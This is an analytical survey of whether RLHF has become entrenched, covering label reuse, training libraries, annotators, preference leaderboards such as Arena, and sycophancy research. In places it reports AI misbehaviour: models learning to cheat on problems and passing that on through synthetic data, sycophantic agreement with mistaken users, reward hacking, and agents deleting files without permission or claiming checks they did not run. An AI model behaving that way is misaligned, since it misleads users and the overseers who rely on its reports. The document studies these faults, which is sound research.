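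Contract terms may also have helped keep human labels in use. UltraFeedback, a dataset from October 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labelers. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, which sells chips to AI developers and trains its own models, point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of such data. Their own dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 human-labeled samples under a license that permits commercial use. They also argue that GPT-4 was less accurate than the best reward models trained on human labels, which would be another reason to pay people for labels.

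NVIDIA then reused the labels. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its December report on a small open model, describes a reward model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, on machine-made safety pairs and on commercially usable votes from Arena, a website best known for its leaderboard, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The reward model was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward

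$$R = -10F - |p_1-h_1| - |p_2-h_2| - |p_r-h_r|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two replies' helpfulness scores in the data, from 1 to 5, and $h_r$ is their ranking, from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The $p$ terms are the model's predictions of these numbers, and $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the scores are 5 and 2 and the ranking is 1, a model that predicts 4, 2 and 2 gets a reward of −2, while perfect predictions get 0. The old labels thus directly determine what the reward model learns, which in turn determines what the policy learns. Yang, Liu and colleagues, another NVIDIA team, reused both the dataset and the reward-model recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026).

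These are clear cases of label reuse, but the format had changed. Anthropic's early labelers used an eight-point scale, and Lambert notes that the researchers reduced their ratings to a choice between two replies for training. NVIDIA's reward model still compares two replies, but it learns how good each one is and how far apart they are. Developers could therefore use more information than which reply won while still relying on comparisons.

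Labels also lose value with age. According to Lambert, comparisons work best when the replies come from the model in training or a close relative, because each model has its own patterns of writing. Two short replies from a weak 2022 model are a poor guide to choosing between two replies from a 2026 model. A laboratory that wants the best results has to keep buying new comparisons, and each time it could buy something else. Its old comparisons therefore give it less reason to stay with the method than a large stock of working FORTRAN gave programmers to stay with that language.

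### Old prompts and new scores

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes eight stages of post-training for an Amazon model, most of which use checkable tasks or other signals. For the final stage, which the paper calls RLHF, the team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, had the policy write new replies, and scored those replies with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 instead of buying new human labels.

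Amazon's researchers compared three datasets before choosing the oldest, HH-RLHF. HelpSteer3 had more varied prompts, but the reward model scored replies to them inconsistently. Reward scores rose slowly during training, while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Replies to HH-RLHF's prompts were easier to score, but training on the full set damaged coding and other skills, so the researchers removed about 36,000 records with empty or otherwise defective replies. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 39% to 53%.

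Amazon's reuse of prompts is weaker evidence of entrenchment than NVIDIA's reuse of labels, because training on a label passes somebody's recorded preference to a new model, while a prompt is only a request. Amazon would have needed prompts for other methods too, and could have used the same 75,815 to collect example answers for imitation or to have a model mark replies against written criteria. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) likewise drew most of its 1.25 million prompts from sets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with no human annotators involved. Such reuse shows that ready-made prompts are convenient, not that anyone is still training on preference judgements from 2022.

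Some older judgements may still have reached Rufus-Air through its reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. People checked a small part of the data, and language models guided by those checks handled much of the rest. The team first tried to keep only the prompts and generate new replies, but found this too expensive at that scale and kept the existing replies, as the theory of lock-in predicts. However, the team gave up newer data for the same method, not a different method.

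Liu and colleagues considered their data suitable for reward models that allow circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They still used the Bradley–Terry formula, "primarily for comparability and simplicity, as it remains the dominant choice" among open reward models. Using the same formula makes models easier to compare because others adopted it earlier, so this is direct evidence of path dependence, though it concerns a formula and not RLHF as a whole. The choice doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. Their best model beat earlier open reward models on all seven tests they used, and when they tested variants of an older model with different training formulas, none did better on average than the original.

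Open reward models had also become much alike. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, the standard test of such models, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. A newcomer that downloads one to save money is therefore likely to get a reward model much like the ones its competitors use.

### Training software

PPO was hard to run on large language models because it requires holding several models in memory at once, including the policy, the reference model and the reward model, and switching repeatedly between generating answers and learning from them. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released software for this (DeepSpeed, 2023). *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi et al., 2023) describes a pipeline designed for "one-to-one correspondence" with the three steps of InstructGPT, all run by a single script.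 Because OpenAI had reported that two optional features helped, the team included them, though other projects often left them out.

The software made RLHF much cheaper to try. On eight rented chips, the reinforcement learning step for a model with 13 billion parameters took nine hours and cost about $290, excluding the first two steps, the human labels and any failed attempts. Still, developers no longer needed to know how to build an RLHF system. Nobody had yet published DPO in the spring of 2023, so the software helped RLHF more than its later rivals.

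Much of the engineering was useful for other methods too. Writing answers accounted for only about a fifth of the computation in the reinforcement learning step, but it could take much of the time because a model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Yao and colleagues got much of their speedup by making the model write answers faster. Any method in which a model learns from its own answers, including training on mathematics problems where a program checks the result, also needs fast writing. The parts specific to RLHF were the reward model and PPO's value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

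Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, maintains TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), the most downloaded of the main libraries. TRL's first code dates from 2020 or earlier. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes how the field's preferred design kept changing. PPO made the reward model look essential, but DPO, published in 2023, worked without one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), published in 2024, was among the methods that followed. It has a model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average, using scores from a reward model or a simple check. Hugging Face concludes that software designed around the original kind of reward model would have been "obsolete twice over".

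By March 2026 TRL offered more than 75 training methods. Its stable core, which Hugging Face promises not to change without warning, still included a trainer for reward models, alongside trainers for imitation, DPO and GRPO. PPO, the algorithm at the center of InstructGPT, was no longer in the core, and the online manual, Hugging Face's *TRL*, lists its trainer as experimental.

Hugging Face also compared TRL with other libraries, including OpenRLHF and verl, which suit larger training runs.

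| Library | Preference methods without reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Monthly downloads | Stars on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO and many variants | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| verl | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and others | 101,600 | 20,200 |

About two years after GRPO's publication, all three libraries supported both GRPO and PPO, so a developer using any of them could switch between the two without adopting a new library. This is strong evidence against entrenchment of the training algorithm, at least among developers who use open software.

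The usage figures are harder to interpret. TRL had about 30 times as many downloads as verl but fewer stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Automated systems may download a library many times a day, while a large company may install it once and use it for months. The figures also don't show which algorithm people ran, and Hugging Face acknowledges that most use is private. They do show that many people depend on TRL. Two other popular tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, use its code, and their software could break when Hugging Face renamed a setting. People who depend on TRL would find it hard to leave, but Hugging Face can add new algorithms without making them switch libraries, so an entrenched library can make it easier to abandon the method it was first built for.

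Recent training systems show the same flexibility. Amazon adapted one open-source system to run both imitation and every kind of reinforcement learning for Rufus-Air. NVIDIA used batches of 128 prompts with 16 answers each for tasks with checkable answers, then again for RLHF. Once a company has such a system, adding an RLHF stage mostly means choosing prompts and a source of scores. This helps explain why companies still use RLHF as one stage among several, but it doesn't imply that they are stuck with it.

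### Annotators and the companies that employ them

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. NVIDIA found its annotators through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Three to five people judged each sample and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code.

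The choice of annotation company can affect the data. Scale AI's annotators tended to express strong preferences, while Translated's more often said one reply was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained their workers differently, although the prompts also differed. A developer that changes supplier may therefore get different labels even if its instructions stay the same.

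Lambert describes a labeling industry with some features of lock-in. Labeling companies often discount the first batches to get customers "hooked". A typical contract delivers data weekly for about six weeks, and the customer needs working training software from the start, or it can't tell the supplier what to improve before the contract ends. A laboratory that already has this software gets more from the same money than a newcomer.

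But the shortage of skilled annotators also works against lock-in, because each new customer makes it harder for the next to hire them. Lambert reports that suppliers favor large or famous customers and that customers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. Small companies that can't get good human comparisons have a reason to use alternatives, and many do.

Demand has also moved away from simple comparisons. Lambert says that, besides preference data, the main uses of human labor are now writing prompts and creating tasks that the best models still find difficult. Wang and colleagues observed in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to produce data, despite having the strongest models. A labeling company can reuse its recruiters, payment systems and quality checks for this work, but a crowd-worker who is good at choosing the friendlier of two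 replies may not be able to write a hard physics problem.

Building training environments, simulated settings where a model practices a task, takes different skills again. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used one that imitates an office, with five databases, 26 tools and 690 tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. A program checks whether the databases end up in the right state, so nobody compares answers. This example shows that a developer can need people to design a task and its check without needing people to rank the results. It isn't evidence that annotation companies are making the same move, because NVIDIA adapted the environment from an academic test.

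Human judgement has been harder to replace than any particular way of recording it. Liu and colleagues couldn't get satisfactory results when language models sorted the preference data without human help. Companies may therefore keep paying annotators because people still improve the results, not because the contracts are already paid for.

### Inertia in how models behave

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* in May 2026. It argues that the behavior companies choose for today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. The essay covers what models should do, as set out in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, rather than how companies train them to do it, but some of its reasoning also applies to RLHF.

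One of Forethought's arguments concerns synthetic data, text that one model writes and a company uses to train another. In an experiment Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, then kept only its reasoning from attempts in which it had not cheated. A second model trained on this reasoning still became more inclined to cheat. If habits can pass between models this way, the effects of RLHF could outlast its use. The replies that Amazon trained Rufus-Air to imitate included some from DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose makers use RLHF, according to Wang and colleagues. Rufus-Air may therefore have picked up preferences from other companies' training before its own RLHF stage began. But imitation also makes RLHF easier to drop, since a company can copy much of the resulting behavior by training on another model's replies. Forethought expects that developers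 can correct obvious, narrow habits with new data, and worries more about broad attitudes.

Forethought's argument about institutions is the most relevant to whether a training method becomes entrenched. A company may have tuned its training to one style of guidance, which would make it hard to switch between detailed rules and a general description of good character. Staff would have to negotiate the change, and the company would give up behavior it had already tested in billions of conversations. A new training method could bring the same risk, because it might change a model in ways nobody had checked. Forethought presents these difficulties as plausible but doesn't measure them. The history of TRL suggests that the software changes would take little work, but it is weak evidence of how much retesting a company with hundreds of millions of users would need.

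According to the essay, public norms will also keep some AI behavior from changing. If people are used to politically impartial chatbots, for example, they may object when a company makes one that isn't. This hardly applies to training methods, since few users know or care whether a company used PPO or DPO.

Users notice when a chatbot's manner changes, and Forethought cites the difficulty OpenAI had in retiring GPT-4o. Businesses that build on a model also rely on what it will and won't do. A company can still change its training method if the new model behaves much like the old one, but these expectations become an obstacle when the new method is meant to change the behavior, for instance by making the model less flattering.

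## Leaderboards and tests based on what people prefer

Whether a chatbot trained to flatter less counts as better than the previous version depends on the test. Suppose that people comparing two answers respond to both substance and manner, and that the two effects add up in the Bradley–Terry formula. Two companies start with identical models. One trains on human preferences and improves its model by 0.2 in substance and 0.4 in manner. The other trains on problems with checkable answers and gains 0.5 in substance alone. People will choose the first model about 52% of the time, although the second improved more in substance and would score higher on a test of correct answers.

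Preference tests are a reasonable way to evaluate chatbots, since manner matters, but they can cause lock-in when they determine which methods get money and attention. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares this with IQ testing. If schools give fewer resources to children with low scores, those children do worse on later tests, which seems to confirm the first result. Similarly, methods that do badly on a popular benchmark attract less investment and keep doing badly. The paper's main example is neural networks versus older statistical methods, not RLHF. The same loop would apply to RLHF only if preference tests strongly influenced developers and gave different results from other tests about which training works best.

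### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The most influential preference test began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Visitors type a prompt and see answers from two models the site picked. They can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote.

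In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because many different people would struggle to apply one grading scale consistently. They first turned the votes into Elo ratings and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives better statistical estimates. RLHF fits reward models with the same formula and loss, but Arena gives each chatbot one score for everything visitors asked it, instead of scoring single answers. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points on Arena's scale is predicted to win 64% of the votes between them that aren't ties.

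Arena and RLHF share a formula, but it matters more that they rely on the same kind of judgement. In both, people choose which of two answers they like better after a fairly short look, so training a policy to win such comparisons also prepares it for Arena.

By January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. By June 2026, Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users. Developers clearly care about the results, since *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

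### From votes to training data and back

Each comparison also gives developers data. A company that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data involving them, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Some developers use the votes directly, as NVIDIA did for its reward model.

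In October 2026, Arena itself trained image generators on 5 million of its visitors' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit written criteria. One of them, a version of the open model FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the site's live ranking, which is also based on visitors' votes. The result doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the written criteria. It also concerns images, where popular taste is a more reasonable goal than it is for medical questions.

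A month later, Arena reported contrary evidence. Its researchers had AI agents try out applications that a model had built, and used the agents' findings as the only reward in reinforcement learning. The model gained 50 Arena points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 57%. So a developer can do well on a preference leaderboard without training on preferences, at least when people are voting on whether something works.

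### Longer answers and the attempts to correct for them

The labelers in the 2020 summarization study tended to prefer longer summaries, and later judges also tended to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters. The judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the chatbot wins. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could easily change the score of the reference model itself, a version of GPT-4, by telling it to be more or less wordy.

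| Instruction to the same model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be verbose | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction uses a regression to predict the judge's choice from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length between the answers. The researchers then use it to estimate what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long. This removes most of the reward for padding, though a concise model is still at some disadvantage.

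Dubois and colleagues supported their correction by showing that it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. That check is sensible if the goal is to predict Arena votes cheaply, but it compares one preference test with another, and Arena's voters also like longer answers. Machine judges add another bias. In September 2026, Arena found that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers.

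Arena's organizers introduced a similar correction, called style control, in August 2024. They added differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry regression, so that these features could account for some of the wins. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25 for a difference of one standard deviation. Between two otherwise equal models, a difference of that size gives the one with longer answers 56% of the votes and a lead of 43 rating points. Under style control, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking became the default in 2025.

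Neither correction distinguishes padding from length that makes an answer better. If better models write longer answers because they include more useful information, controlling for length unfairly lowers their scores. Arena now says that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do" and that the real concern is style that hides mistakes, which is a reason to measure mistakes directly.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

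In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Sara Hooker, who wrote "The Hardware Lottery", was one of its senior authors. She and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate ranking for models that read images. The highest of many noisy scores overstates quality even if all the versions are identical. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

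To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the site had not claimed a difference between them. This is correct, although a company advertising its rank may leave out the margins. LMArena also rejects a simulation in which private testing added up to 100 points, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores themselves. Singh and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the size of that effect, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena puts the real boost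 at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It adds that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and promises to mark some scores as provisional.

The organizers have the better case on statistical error. But in their reply they also call helping companies find their best models "a good thing", and they overlook a problem with it. A company that tries 27 versions on the public and keeps the favorite is doing best-of-N selection, with voters in place of the reward model and whole chatbots in place of answers. This selects for approval, whatever training method the company used. More votes can't fix that, because the winner may really be the version voters like most, and its lead would then remain.

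The other half of the dispute was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the site, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

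To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, which uses GPT-4o to judge answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
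|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The organizers replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a machine judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the same models would rise on Arena itself. Still, the models' win rate doubled while their exam results stayed flat, which suggests that they learned what Arena's users ask and like rather than more about the world. Familiarity with past prompts may help on the live site too, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

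The researchers trained these models by imitation, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. A preference leaderboard therefore favors whoever has data from its voters, but it doesn't especially favor using that data for RLHF.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 the same month. In its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. The model that people could download was different.

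LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reported that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized entries and that Meta had labeled the model experimental. LMArena tightened its policies and said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

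Meta evidently valued a high Arena score enough to prepare a model for it. But developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model, so even Meta treated winning votes and making the better product as separate goals. Meta also lost some credibility when this became known, which makes the tactic less attractive to other companies.

### Tests of reward models

Developers also use preference tests to choose reward models for RLHF. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%. The items cover chat, safety and reasoning, and many of the reasoning answers are objectively right or wrong.

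RewardBench 2 followed in 2025 with new prompts from real users. Most items have one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25% on them. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. The paired format has also spread beyond text. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 expert-annotated pairs for each of four tasks that involve images.

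How well a reward model's score predicts policy quality depends on how a developer uses the model. RewardBench 2 found that scores closely matched performance in best-of-N sampling but predicted it less well in PPO. Very poor reward models produced poor policies in PPO, but among good ones, a higher score did not reliably mean a better policy. A reward model built on a different base model from the policy could also do badly despite a high score.

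In 2025, Noam Razin and colleagues gave one reason why a more accurate reward model may not train a policy faster. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs them to be far enough apart. Suppose one reward model scores four answers 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, which is the correct order. Another scores the same answers 0, 2, 1 and 3, which swaps the middle two. The first model is more accurate, but its scores are so close together that they give the policy little signal, so the second may train it faster.

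A good average can also hide specific faults. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model had preferred the correct answer and added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama then switched to the user's answer on 24% of MMLU questions and 51% of a set of school mathematics problems. A model from the Allen Institute switched on 50% and 76%. A developer who chose either model for its benchmark rank could end up training a policy to agree with mistaken users.

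### Ratings and experiments on a company's own users

Companies with their own chatbots can learn what people like without Arena. They can count thumbs-up ratings or run an A/B test, which gives some users the old model and others the new one, then compares how often each group returns. In a 2023 experiment at the chatbot company Chai, Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of engagement in user conversations and used it to pick the chatbot's replies. They tested this on groups of 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The training signal and the test both measured almost the same thing, engagement, and neither measured whether the replies benefited users.

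Before releasing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, xAI quietly gave it to some users for two weeks and reported that users preferred it to the previous model in about 65% of blind comparisons. The company's own safety report showed that sycophancy had risen from 7% to around 20% on its test. xAI released the model anyway and opened its announcement with the preference results. It also reported fewer errors on factual questions, but Arena later found that the Grok 4.1 models had "heavily regressed in factuality". OpenAI, by contrast, had withdrawn a flattering version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, although users in its A/B test had seemed to like it. The two cases suggest that user approval strongly influences release decisions but doesn't always determine them.

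Companies' internal A/B tests are harder to correct than Arena. Arena publishes votes and rankings, so outsiders could audit it, but hardly anyone outside a company can check whether a good A/B result came from longer or more flattering answers.

### Tests that don't depend on approval

Preference tests were never the only way to evaluate language models. Even Chiang and colleagues, presenting Arena in 2024, wrote that the most common method was still a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers could use such tests to show that a method improved accuracy. The tests could also show when a gain was specific to Arena, as the flat MMLU results did in the Cohere experiment.

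*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three newer tests that penalize models for pleasing people. In SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer, and the test counts how often the model abandons the answer. ELEPHANT uses posts in which people ask an internet forum whether they behaved badly, and counts how often the model absolves someone the forum blamed. BullshitBench asks questions based on nonsense. Arena ran it on more than 80 models, and the share of questions on which a model clearly pushed back ranged from 2% to 91%. Differences that large are hard to see in an overall preference score.

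*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Arena's votes and two other preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so votes don't simply reward flattery.

The larger gap is between what people like and what is true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that any ranking built on pooled preferences will favor answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain accuracy. Arena measured this in July 2026. Arena extracted more than 2 million factual claims from models' answers, had search agents check them, and in each contest gave a second verdict to the model whose claims were more likely to be true. It then fitted one set of ratings to both kinds of verdict by minimizing, apart from a small technical term,

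$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each $L$ is a Bradley–Terry loss and $w$ is the weight on factuality, 25% unless a user changes it. The two signals turned out to be "largely orthogonal", with only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top models by preference lost points as $w$ rose. This is good evidence that a preference ranking can favor different models from an accuracy ranking. The combined ranking is optional, though, and the default still counts votes alone. It also keeps the paired format while changing the source of judgement, much as developers have done with training data.

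In October, Arena compared how 27 models behaved in 90,000 real agent sessions, recording faults such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks they hadn't run. Arena is the best-known seller of preference rankings, and since it is adding measures like these, its customers probably want more than votes.

Launch announcements show a similar shift. In November 2025 Google opened its results for Gemini 3 Pro with an Arena score of 1501. In February 2026 its main figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with fixed answers. That same month, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 featured Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works at a command line and a program checks the outcome, and OpenAI featured the same test prominently for GPT-5.3-Codex. These announcements show that by early 2026 a leading developer could present a new model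 as progress without putting a preference score first, so a training method could lower a model's Arena score without looking like a failure. But three announcements from one month are a small sample, and they came from companies selling coding and reasoning, where answers are easiest to check.

Comparisons remained in use for work that no program could check. Anthropic also advertised a lead of about 144 points on GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as legal and financial documents. A language model picks the better of two finished pieces of work, and the results determine an Elo-style rating.

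## How developers responded to sycophancy and reward hacking

If developers were stuck with RLHF, they would have responded to evidence of its faults by patching it rather than switching to another method. But they may also have patched it because nothing better was available, so the cause of each fault matters. Some faults occur because labelers reward a bad answer, and others because the reward model reproduces labelers' good judgement poorly. Better labelers can't prevent the second kind.

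### How agreement earns a reward

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and labelers compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. If they more often pick the answer that agrees, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the chatbot trained on those scores learns to agree.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this chain of events, mainly in data and models from Anthropic. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

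The researchers then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression on these features alone predicted the labelers' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful replies.

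Optimizing against the reward model for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more flattering feedback. When the researchers added a user request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could therefore distinguish flattery from truth better than its ordinary scores suggested.

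In their last experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote persuasive answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to other people's false beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so the persuasive answers had misled them rather than flattered them.

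Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a modest bias among raters can become a strong habit in a policy. Their starting point is the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which PPO only approximates:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement 73% of the time. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. The rate reaches 65% with β = 0.5 and passes 99.9% with β = 0.1. If corrections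 score 1 point higher instead, training with β = 1 cuts agreement to 8%.

Raters can favor agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that, on average, gives correction more reward. Suppose they lean 60–40 toward agreement in nine comparisons out of ten but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. In log-odds, the scale on which the reward model works, the first nine add 3.6 in favor of agreement and the tenth subtracts 4.6, which leaves correction ahead.

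Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor sycophancy. For each of a set of questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic answers more often as N grew, and on the others it chose them less often. This could explain the mixed results at Anthropic, since one reward model can encourage flattery on some questions and honesty on others.

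### Which stage of training is to blame

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, the behavior should jump at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* checked this in three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published a copy after each stage. Besides SycEval and ELEPHANT, the researchers used an older test in which users describe their opinions and then ask which of two positions the model supports. These are the averages for the three families, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy:

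| Test | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (abandons a correct answer) | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Opinion test (sides with the user) | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| ELEPHANT (validates or fails to challenge the user) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increases in sycophancy came from imitation training. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

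This is good evidence that removing preference training wouldn't remove sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the text these models imitated came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the sycophancy may have started there. All three model families also used DPO or a close variant, so the study doesn't test PPO with a reward model. In all three, the preferred replies activated the model's internal representation of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

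How much raters favor agreement also depends on who they are and what a developer asks them. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by researchers at Meta, examined replies to users who had made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Arena's voters preferred the more validating reply to the less validating one by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points. A developer worried about flattery could therefore keep using comparisons but change how it collects them.

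The Meta team also tested 14 commercial and open models, the newest from early 2026, on about 3,300 messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently make a model that rarely agrees inappropriately on this test, but the results don't show which training methods achieved this.

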